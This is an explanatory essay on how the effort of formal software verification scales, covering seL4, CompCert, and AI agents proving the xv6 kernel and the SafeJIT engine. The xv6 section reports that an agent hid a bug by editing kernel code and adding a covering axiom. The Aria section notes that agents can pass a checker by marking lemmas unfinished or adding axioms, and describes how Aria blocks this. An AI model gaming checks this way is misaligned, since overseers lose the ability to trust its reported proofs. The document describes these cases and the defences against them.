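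In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof of the theorem IP = PSPACE. It shows that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP, so the claim that a time-limited program has no bug has an interactive proof even if it has no short certificate.

The method replaces logic with arithmetic. Suppose a formula with n true-or-false variables is true exactly for the runs on which the program fails. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The formula is then a polynomial that equals 1 for each failing run and 0 otherwise. The program has no bug exactly when the polynomial's values over all 2<sup>n</sup> assignments sum to zero. Both parties calculate modulo a prime p larger than 2<sup>n</sup>,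 which keeps a positive count of failures from becoming zero.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up the polynomial over all values of the others and sends the result, a polynomial g in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals zero, the total the prover claimed. It then picks a random number r below p and asks the prover to justify the value g(r).
3. They repeat this for each remaining variable, with the value from the previous round as the new total. At the end every variable has a number, and the verifier evaluates the original polynomial itself.

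If the program has a bug, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round to make the total zero. A false polynomial of degree d agrees with the true one at most at d points, so a random r almost always leaves the prover with another false value to justify, and the verifier catches it in the last round. With 100 variables and degree at most 1,000, the chance of missing the false claim is below one in 10<sup>25</sup>. The verifier needs only 100 rounds, although there are about 10<sup>30</sup> assignments.

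The prover still has to compute the sums, which may take exponential time, as Couillard, Czerner and colleagues note in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023). They reduced the prover's extra work by building it on the compact formulas that model checkers already use, so proving a result takes time proportional to the time needed to compute it.

*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) extended this approach to a full model checker. In the experiments, the prover had up to 15 minutes, while the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds. The chance of accepting a wrong result never exceeded about one in four million. The verifier's work grows linearly with the length of the solver's execution trace (the list of operations it performed) and with the square of the number of variables. The trace is usually much shorter than the computation, but in the worst case it can also grow exponentially.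 The solver was almost six times slower on average than NuSMV, an established model checker without this kind of certification.

### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, needs no exchange of questions. The computer that will run the code publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only its own memory. The code's producer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program what must be proved, then runs a proof checker to confirm that the proof establishes it. If someone has tampered with the program, the computer rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program still obeys the policy.

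The producer has to supply the whole proof, which usually includes, for each loop, a statement that stays true on every repetition. Checking takes time roughly proportional to the length of the program and its proof, even if finding the proof took years. A gate that accepts only upgrades with proofs works the same way. But a program can obey a memory policy and still return bad plans, and a proof that a planner meets its full specification may be much longer.

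### Using a fixed checker with a stronger prover

All this supports part of the optimistic case. The checker can stay small and unchanged while the prover becomes much more capable, and nobody has to trust the prover. Donaldson points out that when language models write proofs, their mistakes waste time, but a proof checker will reject a false proof, provided the checker has no errors. Some researchers train models to use such a checker. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes "self-proving models", which have to prove each answer to a verifier. Any prover has only a small probability of getting a wrong answer past the verifier, but a model may fail to prove some of its correct answers.

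A stronger prover can find more of the answers a fixed checker accepts, but it cannot make the checker accept more answers. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) demonstrated this with small programs that combine eight inputs through seven logical operations. A repair procedure had to choose the operations so that the program produced a target behaviour. When the checker returned, for each wrong program, an input on which that program failed, the procedure needed about 10 calls to the checker on average, compared with 1,094 when it simply tried programs in order. Either way, it could reach the same 2,187 behaviours. If the rules allowed it to change only four of the operations, it could reach only 81, however good its search. These call counts do not measure how much total computing time the feedback saved.

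A fixed checker also needs a formal claim to check. Chen and colleagues explain that classical interactive proofs apply to mathematically defined computations, but not to ones that rely on outside answers from human judgement or web searches. No method works for every computation that uses outside answers, because the result might depend on each one, and the verifier would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues give methods for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. If 1 per cent can change without affecting the result, the verifier in one of their protocols needs to check only on the order of 100 answers, even if the computation used a million. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power. It also cannot establish whether the human judgements were right.

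A system that verifies itself has to find the proof as well as check it, so it may not keep pace with its own growing complexity even if checking is fast. If finding a proof takes exponentially longer with each upgrade, the gate will spend most of its time waiting for one.

Proof search is intractable in general, but Donaldson suggests that finding proofs may be easier than the worst case implies. He thinks writing a proof is more like programming than like solving an NP-hard problem (one at least as hard as every problem in NP). Difficult instances of NP-hard problems may have no structure that a solver can use, but a programmer usually has some idea of why a program works, and much of the proof consists of making that idea precise. Donaldson bases this view partly on his experience in 2026, when AI helped him complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before.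 One researcher's experience does not show how the effort grows with larger programs. The comparison with programming is also weaker for a neural network planner, because training produces its weights without an explanation of why they work.

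## How the cost of proving software correct grows with its size

The best evidence of how the effort of finding proofs grows in practice comes from several teams that have proved large programs correct and recorded how much work it took. The most closely studied program is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and a microkernel keeps that part small by leaving jobs such as storing files to ordinary programs. Researchers in Sydney wrote seL4 and used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that its C code never does anything its formal specification rules out.

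### What seL4 and CompCert cost

Published figures for seL4 differ widely, mostly because they cover different things. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel, says seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covers 7,500 lines of the C. It leaves out the assembly code and the other 1,200 lines of C, which start the kernel. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, explains the main differences in the figures for the original proof in his blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025).

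| Figure for seL4 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 165,000 lines | Manually written proofs in the original verification |
| 200,000 lines | The same, plus libraries and automatically generated proofs |
| 480,000 lines | Specifications and proofs by 2014 |
| Over 600,000 lines | All seL4 proofs by 2017, including security properties |
| 11 person-years | Proving seL4 itself |
| 20 person-years | The same, plus proof libraries that other projects can reuse |
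| 25 person-years | Design, documentation, programming and proof together |

*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) gives about 12 person-years, close to the lowest count, and a cost of $350 per line of code, or about $3 million for 8,500 lines. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost at about five times that of good ordinary engineering for embedded systems, but below that of full high-assurance certification.

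CompCert is a C compiler, a program that translates C into machine code. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq to prove that the translation preserves what the C program does. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original version had about 35,000 lines of Coq, of which 13 per cent was the compiler and the rest specification and proof. Donaldson counts 42,000 lines, with 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the meaning of the languages involved and 32,000 for the proof. The test generator Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

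By these counts, seL4 has about 19 lines of proof per line of code, and CompCert about five. This doesn't mean compilers take less work to verify, because the ratio ignores how much the specification requires. Heiser illustrates this with a sorting program. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be as long as the input and in increasing order. A program that returns 0, 1, 2 for every list of three numbers meets it. Requiring every output number to occur in the input rules that program out, but a program could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each added requirement lengthens the proof of a correct sorting program without changing its code.

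Heiser therefore compares verified systems by the size of their specifications as well as their code. Four of his examples, in thousands of lines, are:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |

Ironclad has nearly as much code as seL4 but a fifth as much proof. Its specification is shorter, and its developers used an automatic prover. People guided the other three proofs step by step. Heiser expects that automatic provers won't be able to handle anything as complex as seL4 for some time.

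### The square law

In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured proofs and found that a proof's size grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves. Matichuk (2018) gives the full data in *Automation for Proof Engineering*.

The study covers 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results from which engineers build a large proof. They come from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other software proofs in Isabelle. The size of a statement is the number of different definitions needed to express it, including the definitions those rely on. For example, to state that a planner never returns a forbidden action, an engineer needs definitions of a plan, an action and a permitted action, and of everything used to define those. The size of a proof is its number of lines, including the proofs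 of all the lemmas it uses from the same project.

Matichuk fitted a quadratic curve to each of the six projects. For the statements as the engineers had written them, the curves accounted for 15 to 85 per cent of the variation in proof size. The poorest fit came from lemmas that mentioned large definitions their proofs never used. For instance, "1 is odd" is more specific than "2n + 1 is odd", though the same argument proves both. After Matichuk stopped counting definitions that the proofs didn't use, the curves accounted for 69 to 94 per cent of the variation.

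The closest fit was for the proofs of seL4's invariants, which are properties that stay true whatever the kernel does. On the fitted curve, a statement of size 400 needs about 5,300 lines of proof, and one of size 800 needs about 24,300, or 4.6 times as many. The main invariant theorem has size 949 and took 32,214 lines to prove, compared with about 34,900 on the curve.

According to Matichuk, the cost grows this way because engineers have to check every property against every part of the program. If a kernel has 10 invariants and 10 operations, they must prove that each operation preserves each invariant, which makes 100 cases. With 20 of each, there are 400. Better automation can make each case easier to prove, and Matichuk developed a language called Eisbach for writing reusable proof procedures that do this. But doubling both the invariants and the operations still quadruples the number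 of cases to prove, unless one argument can cover many of them.

Engineers can't use the improved measure directly to predict costs, because they don't know which definitions a proof will use until they have finished it. The data points also overlap, because the proof of a large lemma includes the proofs of smaller lemmas in the same sample. This overlap may make the pattern look more regular than it would among independent programs. And a good quadratic fit doesn't establish that the exponent is exactly 2.

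The law is also of little use for comparing projects, because the coefficient of the squared term varies nearly 700-fold across the six. Heiser measures specifications in lines instead of definitions, and his figures also vary between projects. Dividing each proof's length by the square of its specification's length, both in thousands of lines, gives about 7 for seL4 and 8 for SeKVM, but 48 for CertiKOS.

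Outside software, the pattern often fails. Klein and colleagues report that a later study of about 200 entries in Isabelle's public archive found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, though many of the best fits were software proofs. Some short statements are extremely hard to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line but took more than 350 years to prove, and a programmer could write a short program that is correct only if the theorem is true. A program with 100,000 complicated lines, on the other hand, is easy to verify if it always stops before reaching them and its specification requires it to stop. Matichuk expects such cases to be rare in ordinary software, where most of the work is checking each property across the whole program.

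### From statements to code and working time

The square law concerns statements, and a statement's size can differ greatly from the size of the code it describes. Two other findings from seL4 tentatively link the law to code size and working time. Klein and colleagues report that the length of the specification for each kernel operation grew in proportion to the length of the C code that implements it, with correlations above 0.9. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found that working time grew in proportion to lines of proof. Across the main parts of the seL4 project, a straight line accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in person-weeks.

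If all three relationships hold, the effort of proving a program correct grows with the square of its code size, and the exponent k in the yardstick is about 2. A kernel three times the size of seL4 would then take 99 person-years instead of 11, and one ten times the size would take 1,100. Klein and colleagues caution that the three studies measured different things. In particular, nobody has shown that the number of definitions in a statement grows in step with the number of lines in a specification. All the evidence linking specifications to code also comes from a single kernel of about 10,000 lines, so the 1,100 figure is an extrapolation well beyond the data.

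Some later proofs take less work because they build on earlier ones. After proving that seL4's code matches its specification, the team proved security properties, such as that no program can change data without permission. They found these properties much easier to prove for the specification than for the code, and the earlier proof ensures that they also hold for the code. Matichuk counts about 8,100 lines in the proof about changing data, compared with about 67,900 in one stage of the proof that the code matches its specification.

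### Splitting a system into modules

If the effort needed for a proof grows with the square of the size of its statement, engineers could save a lot of work by dividing a system into modules and proving each one correct separately. For example, if one statement of size 100 takes 10,000 units of effort to prove, ten independent statements of size 10 take 100 units each, or 1,000 in total.

Modules in a real system aren't independent. Each one relies on others through an interface, and its specification has to describe what passes through that interface. If this adds the same amount to each of the ten specifications, the saving shrinks quickly:

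| Size added to each module by its interface | Cost of proving all ten modules | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 5 | 2,250 | 78% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 60% |
| 20 | 9,000 | 10% |

With interfaces of size 22 or more, the separate proofs take more work than the single one. Somebody also has to prove that the modules work together. If each interface has size 5 and this final proof covers all ten interfaces at once, its statement has size 50. That adds 2,500 units of work, for a total of 4,750.

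Modularity matters even more as the system grows. With 100 modules of the same kind, the separate proofs take 22,500 units of work, ten times as much as for 10 modules, so this work grows with an exponent of 1. But a final proof that covers all 100 interfaces at once would take 250,000 units, a hundred times as much as for 10 modules. To keep the overall exponent low, engineers have to break up the final proof too, for example by combining modules into subsystems whose interfaces stay small.

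Heiser and colleagues applied this idea in LionsOS, an operating system for devices such as cars and aircraft. They built it on seL4 from small modules with narrow interfaces, and cite the square law as a reason. Its network driver, for example, only translates between a particular network card and a standard interface. A separate module shares the card among programs, and the driver cannot read the data being sent. Because seL4 enforces these boundaries, engineers should be able to verify each module on its own. In tests that required frequent switching between modules, LionsOS ran faster than Linux and the other systems its designers compared it with, so the design need not make a system slow. But the designers have postponed verifying LionsOS itself, so nobody has yet measured the expected reduction in proof effort. They also kept the modules simple by fixing the set of components in advance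 and writing separate policies for each use, which would be harder in a general-purpose system.

Donaldson quotes a report by members of the seL4 project, who wrote that interfaces between parts of a proof are "rarely small or stable", and that a fully modular proof often adds complexity elsewhere. They did divide the major proof steps among several people. But Heiser doubts that splitting up the kernel would have made it less work to verify, because almost everything in seL4 is connected to everything else. He says that systems presented as simpler or more modular versions of seL4 have always given up some generality or performance.

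### Proving a program again after a change

A system that keeps upgrading itself needs a new proof for each upgrade, and the work required depends on how much of the old proof still holds. Suppose the square law applies and the whole old proof can be reused. Going from size 100 to 101 then takes 201 units of work, the difference between 101<sup>2</sup> and 100<sup>2</sup>. The same addition to a system of size 1,000 takes 2,001 units, because the new part has to be checked against everything already there. Reuse helps much less with large upgrades. Tripling a system from size 100 to 300 raises the total work from 10,000 to 90,000 units, so even perfect reuse saves only a ninth of it.

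In practice, changes also break old proofs. The seL4 team added reply capabilities, a feature that lets a program answer a message it has received. According to Donaldson, this required substantial changes to existing proofs, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. That is about an eleventh of the effort the original proof took.

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted this kind of difficulty in 1979. They argued that a dedicated researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it would then stay the same, but that real programs need constant modification. They saw no reason why proving a changed program correct should take less work than proving the first version. seL4 supports their concern about the effort required but contradicts this last claim, since a person-year is far less than the original verification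 took. The seL4 team has also kept its proofs up to date for years while adding features and supporting new hardware.

Automated proofs also become harder to maintain as code grows. Amazon Web Services uses Dafny, a programming language whose verifier leaves most of the proof work to an automatic solver. Donaldson relays reports from the company that verified code stopped verifying after small, apparently unrelated edits. The solver searches by rules of thumb, and even renaming a variable or reordering statements can change how the search proceeds. The code may still be correct, but a check that requires proofs would reject it. Engineers on Amazon's authorization system, which decides who may access what, reported that these failures became more of a problem as the code grew and eventually delayed releases.

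Researchers have started to build tools that repair broken proofs. One tool, Pumpkin Patch, takes an old proof and a corrected version of it, and produces a patch that engineers can apply to other proofs broken by the same change. When Ringer and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, the tool could handle only simple changes. They noted that poor support for maintenance discouraged experts from modifying a system after verifying it. Donaldson thinks the 1979 objection would be much weaker if language models could largely automate such repairs.

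## Proofs of software written by AI

By 2026 researchers had begun to use AI agents, which are language models that can also search files, edit them and run programs, to write and repair proofs. Donaldson dates the change to the leading models of late 2025, which he found far better at formal proof than earlier ones.

### How an agent writes a proof

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that shows the basic loop of writing, checking and revising a proof. Aria gives the name of a lemma to Claude Code, an agent made for ordinary programming. The agent looks up the statement, reads the definitions and earlier lemmas around it, and writes a complete proof. If the proof checker rejects the proof, Aria sends the agent the step that failed, the error message and whatever remained to be proved at that point. The agent revises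 its proof and tries again, up to 30 times.

Suppose the lemma is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The agent might try induction, which means proving the claim for the empty list and then showing that it still holds after adding an item x to the front. Reversing the longer list puts x at the end, and the checker rejects the attempt because no earlier lemma covers reversing a list that ends in x. The error message shows this missing step, so the agent can prove a small extra lemma, that reversing a list ending in x gives x followed by the rest in reverse. Its second attempt then succeeds.

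An agent can get past even a flawless checker by changing what has to be proved. Proof assistants let users mark a lemma as unfinished and move on, or add an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. Aria blocks both kinds of edit and confirms that no lemma on its list has disappeared or changed.

The quality of a proof assistant's error messages affects the cost of writing proofs with AI. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAIN* that the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), when run from the command line, might report only that a step found no matching term. It doesn't show which facts were available at that step, and it stops at the first error. Their agent, RAIN, retrieves those facts and temporarily skips the failed part to collect later errors too. It proved about as many theorems as general coding agents did. When it used the same model as the agent it was compared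 with, it cost 49 per cent less than Claude Code and 17 per cent less than OpenAI's Codex.

### Success rates on theorems with known proofs

Researchers usually test these systems by deleting a proof that people wrote and asking the AI for a new one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with seL4 in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They trained AutoReal-Prover, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on explanations of about 200,000 steps from the seL4 proofs, leaving out the theorems they would test it on. The model writes each proof in one attempt, without using the checker's error messages.

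| System | Test set | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, using GPT-4 (earlier work) | Selected seL4 theorems | 340 | 27% |
| AutoReal-Prover | seL4 theorems from all ten parts of the proof | 660 | 52% |
| AutoReal-Prover | Three security projects in Isabelle's archive | 451 | 54% |
| RAIN | Sample from CoqStoq, a collection of Rocq projects | – | 90% |
| Aria, using Claude Opus 4.7 | Core of Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs | 4,257 | 100% |
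| Aria, using Claude Opus 4.7 | Safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries | 217 | 100% |
| Aria, using Claude Opus 4.7 | reglang, a library about regular languages | 318 | 100% |
| Aria, using Claude Opus 4.7 | Iris lemmas that nobody had yet moved to Lean | 72 | 100% |

Earlier AI provers had managed only about one in eight of the reglang theorems. But the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loop, because the models, the theorems and the number of attempts all differ.

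The perfect scores may also partly reflect proofs Claude remembered from training. The Iris project has existed since 2015, so Claude may have seen many of its proofs, and even the 72 lemmas new to Lean already had proofs in Rocq. Zhou and colleagues tested whether memory explained RAIN's results by using a project published after the model's release, and RAIN still proved over 90 per cent of the project's theorems.

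Longer proofs remain harder for at least some methods. Zhou and colleagues cite another seL4 prover, which builds proofs one step at a time. It proved 77 per cent of its test theorems on average, but only about 20 per cent of the 393 whose existing proofs were longer than ten lines.

In all these tests, people had already divided the project into lemmas and stated each one, so the tests did not measure whether an agent could design that structure itself. Verifying a system from the beginning tests whether an agent can both design the structure and prove the lemmas.

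### The xv6 kernel

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich at MIT report that Claude Code agents, under their direction, took 102 days to verify the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that students modify in class. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and its designers did not write it with verification in mind.

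The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system may print "hello world" or one of a specified set of error messages, and nothing else. This holds for eight processor cores running at once, whatever order their steps happen in, and even if the power fails at any moment and the machine restarts. The theorem also covers the shell, several small programs, and files that must survive a restart. It applies to the kernel's 8,725 compiled machine instructions, so a compiler bug could not invalidate it.

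The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about 331,000 of them, and agents wrote the other 1,266,000. That is 190 lines for each line of kernel code, compared with 19 for seL4. The difference is partly because the agents reasoned about individual machine instructions and about hardware details that the seL4 proof takes for granted. They also proved the user programs correct and built a general theory of the processor, which other projects could reuse. The remaining 725,000 or so lines concern the kernel itself. Agents also often spelled out an argument in full where a person would have called an automatic search, because the longer version is faster to check.

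Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 13 bugs along the way, ten of them in the kernel and one in the search program grep. The other two were in the official model of the RISC-V processor and in the tool that translates that model into Lean. In one kernel bug, a user who created enough links to a file could make the link counter wrap round to a negative number, and deleting a link would then crash the kernel.

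Another bug appeared only when the researchers combined two finished proofs. Two parts of the kernel send characters to the console through the same small buffer, and each checks that the buffer has room before writing to it. The separate proofs succeeded, but the combined proof failed because each part was written as if it alone controlled the buffer, so the two could overflow it by writing at the same moment.

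### What the people did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed at least 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Many just named the next function to prove. In the long ones, they told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. They found that agents were poor at choosing abstractions themselves.

For instance, the agents specified every file system operation by its effect on the bytes stored on disk. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after the researchers made them define files and directories first and write the specifications in those terms. Agents also struggled to decide which part of a concurrent program controls which data at each moment, though they could write the proofs once someone had decided this.

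When the researchers did not understand a problem well, an agent could work for days, adding more and more lemmas without getting closer to a proof. They fixed this by discarding the work and starting again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts. Once, an agent could not prove a function correct because the function contained a bug that the agent had not noticed. The agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that covered up the problem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich guard against this by having Rocq list every axiom the main theorem depends on.

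Other agents could take over some of the design work from people. One agent had spent about two days revising a plan for proofs about how cores see each other's changes to memory. The researchers then had a second and a third agent criticise the plan, and the three exchanged revisions about ten times within a few hours. The first agent then finished the proofs in about two hours. However, it was still a person who noticed that the first agent was stuck.

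### Repairing the proof after a change

The theorem is about the compiled kernel, so almost any edit to the source code breaks proofs throughout the project by moving instructions to new addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would be willing to fix the proofs after every compilation. Agents fixed them 26 times. For the 25 repairs with complete records, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the total was 39.5 hours, or 1.8 per cent of the agents' time on the project.

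This is some evidence against De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who expected constant modification to defeat verification. However, most of these updates were mechanical, and the agents had written scripts to replace the changed addresses. The slowest repair took 12.2 hours, after an edit added a check to the C code and so changed what had to be proved. The median of 35 minutes can't fairly be compared with the person-year that seL4's team spent on reply capabilities, because those were a new feature.

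Changes to specifications were slower. When the researchers found that a specification guaranteed too little for another proof to use, agents had to update every file that relied on it. The researchers went through many rounds of this while proving the theorem about the console. Each round took about an hour and often exposed only one more problem.

### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem rules out wrong output, but even a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Running xv6 shows that it does print, but there is no proof that every program keeps making progress or that one program's secrets cannot leak to another. The kernel may also halt deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as memory for records of open files.

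The theorem also depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the theorem to hold on a real machine. This includes the proof checker and the models of the processor, memory and disk. The memory model assumes that other cores see each core's writes in order. The RISC-V standard permits processors that reorder writes, and the theorem does not cover xv6 running on them.

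### SafeJIT

Unlike xv6, whose code stays fixed after the proof is finished, a self-improving system keeps producing new code. In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) describes a verified program that does this in a limited way. SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine, the kind of program browsers use to run code on web pages. Its just-in-time compiler translates parts of a JavaScript program into machine code while the program is running.

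Such compilers produce faster code by assuming that inputs will keep the types they have had so far. If an addition has only received whole numbers, the compiler produces fast code for adding whole numbers, preceded by a check that the next inputs are whole numbers too. If the check fails, the engine switches to slower code that handles every type. If the compiler wrongly leaves out a check, the code can treat a number as a memory address, which attackers can exploit to take over the browser. Ebner cites a Microsoft finding that about 45 per cent of the vulnerabilities recorded since 2019 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, were related to just-in-time compilation.

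The theorem is that SafeJIT never crashes, whatever JavaScript program it receives. For example, it never executes an invalid instruction or accesses memory it isn't allowed to use. To cover machine code that the compiler has not yet generated, the agents wrote a second version of the compiler as a mathematical function in Lean. They proved that this function produces only safe code, for every JavaScript program and every guess about types. Then they proved that the real compiler always produces exactly the same code as the function.

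One finished proof therefore covers an unlimited number of future programs, so nobody has to check each one. A self-improving system would benefit greatly from a similar proof about the process that creates its successors. But SafeJIT's compiler is fixed and builds everything from a limited set of templates, and Ebner says it was designed with the proof in mind. A proof about a planner that could rewrite its successor in any way could not rely on such templates.

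The property is also much weaker than correctness. If SafeJIT wrongly treated some other value as a whole number, it might compute a meaningless sum, but it would store the result as a valid number and continue without crashing. Similarly, an AI that approved upgrades by proving only this property could install a planner that never crashes but always returns useless plans. The weaker property helped keep the proof manageable, since the agents never had to establish which value a piece of code computes. Ebner relies on tests to check that the answers are correct, including a comparison with the established engine Node.js on eleven programs.

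### Two wrong assumptions

One researcher, Gabriel Ebner of Microsoft Research, directed the project, which took four weeks in October and November 2026. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine, the proofs and the report. Ebner wrote about 180 prompts, 68 of which were variants of "Excellent work, please continue!" His most important intervention came on the fifth day, when he noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic, a method that lets a proof about one piece of memory ignore the rest. They had to convert about 28,000 lines of existing proof to use it.

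Ebner also asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions in the trusted base. Within minutes it found two, both of which the engine and the model of the computer relied on. The first involved the instruction cache, a store that a program must successfully clear after replacing instructions, or some processors may keep executing the old ones. SafeJIT did not account for a failure to clear the cache, and the model of the computer omitted the cache. The second assumption was that the operating system would never place data at very high memory addresses, which SafeJIT could not represent.

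The agents had proved the engine safe under both assumptions. After they corrected the model of the system the engine runs on, those proofs failed at the faulty code, and the agents could fix it. The same agent had written both the model and the proofs, so when it alone checked its work, it repeated its mistakes. A reviewer built on a different AI model helped here, but two cases do not show how often different AI models miss the same errors. When the report appeared, Ebner had not released the code or the proofs, so outsiders could not yet look for further errors.

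### Proof size and a second processor

SafeJIT has about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, or 75 lines of Lean for each line of C. An early version had 4,400 lines of C and 45 lines of Lean for each. The increase might be evidence that proofs become disproportionately long as a program grows, and Ebner writes that the proof grew fastest where agents added optimisations to the compiler.

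But the early version ran on only one type of processor, RISC-V. The final count adds a version for x86-64, the type found in most PCs. The two versions share about 4,000 lines of C, which the total counts once, but each needs its own proof because the compiled machine code is different. Separating them gives a different picture:

| Version | Lines of C | Lines of Lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
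| Early, RISC-V | 4,400 | 194,000 | About 45 |
| Final, RISC-V | 5,400 | 221,000 | 41 |
| Final, x86-64 | 5,100 | 264,000 | 52 |

On RISC-V, the ratio fell slightly as the engine gained features. The x86-64 proof is longer even though its compiler has fewer optimisations, partly because a single x86-64 instruction does more. These counts show no sign of the square law, but two counts from one small project can't establish how proof size grows.

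### Which costs fell

All three verified systems are about the same size:

| | seL4 | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 | 6,476 |
| Lines of proof written by people or agents | 165,000 | 1,266,000 | 415,000 |
| Time | 11 person-years | 102 days, two researchers | Four weeks, one researcher |
| What the proof covers | C code | Machine code | Machine code |
| Main property | Meets a full specification | Prints only permitted output | Never crashes |

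If both MIT researchers had worked on all 102 days, they would have spent 204 person-days. Eleven person-years is roughly 2,400 working days, about twelve times as many. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ and the later teams could build on Iris and existing processor models. Ebner in turn reused parts of the xv6 project. The MIT researchers also had long experience with verified software, and a less expert team might not have recognised when an agent was going wrong.

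The difference is still hard to explain unless proofs have become much cheaper to write. The MIT project spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus computer rental, while seL4's proof cost about $3 million. The need for trained specialists also fell. Agents worked on many functions at once, since the proof of each function relied only on the specifications of the functions it called. For SafeJIT's x86-64 version, a coordinating agent wrote those specifications and divided the functions among other agents, which finished the remaining proofs in three days.

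In both projects, people still had to do the design. They also had to decide what to prove, because a checker accepts any valid proof, even if the theorem is useless.

Checking takes longer as proofs get longer, whoever writes them. A full check of the xv6 project takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and the agents spent much of their time waiting for Rocq. They later moved the project to Lean, which halved the length of the proof and made checking about five times faster. Changing one function usually requires rechecking only part of the proof, but changing a basic definition can affect nearly all of it.

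### Larger systems

Comparing the three systems shows that proofs came to take less effort, but the systems are too close in size to show how that effort grows with size. AI may have made checking far more productive without changing the yardstick's exponent k. A one-time improvement like this lets a growing system keep pace for a few more generations. If each generation triples in size and k is 2, a twelvefold gain covers only a little more than one generation.

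A program of a million lines would be about 150 times the size of xv6. If checking time grew in proportion to size, a full check on the same machine would take about eight days. If checking time grew with the square of the size, the check would take about three and a half years, or more than eight months at the speed of the Lean version. More machines would shorten these times, because they can check separate proofs at the same time. These figures are extrapolations, but they show that checking time depends heavily on k even when agents write every line of the proof.

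Large systems also bring practical difficulties. Donaldson points out that researchers often develop verification methods for simplified languages, while real projects mix several languages, build tools and outside libraries. Verifying the compiled program, as both AI projects did, avoids some of these difficulties because everything ends up as machine instructions. But somebody still has to specify what each part of the program should do.

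Donaldson's own project, Keystone, will test how far the approach extends. Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland are collaborating on it, with funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The researchers plan to use AI and proof assistants to build verified software, focusing on the systems that receive users' requests and run language models on them. A proof about such software might establish that one user's request never reaches another user, but not that the model's answers are right, because those depend on the model's weights.

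## Errors in the proof checker and in what lies beneath it

The proofs about seL4, xv6 and SafeJIT count only if the proof checkers that accepted them work correctly. In November 2026 mathematicians received a proof that they could judge almost only by relying on the checker. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. This function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). He published the proof as a Lean library of about 17 million lines, too long for anyone to read.

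### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Human referees have struggled to check long proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes the case of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved it in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said they were 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. Hales then began a project to check it by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

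The Riemann proof took a day, because Alpöge had written it in Lean from the start. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, answered all four:

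1. Is the statement right? Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had examined.
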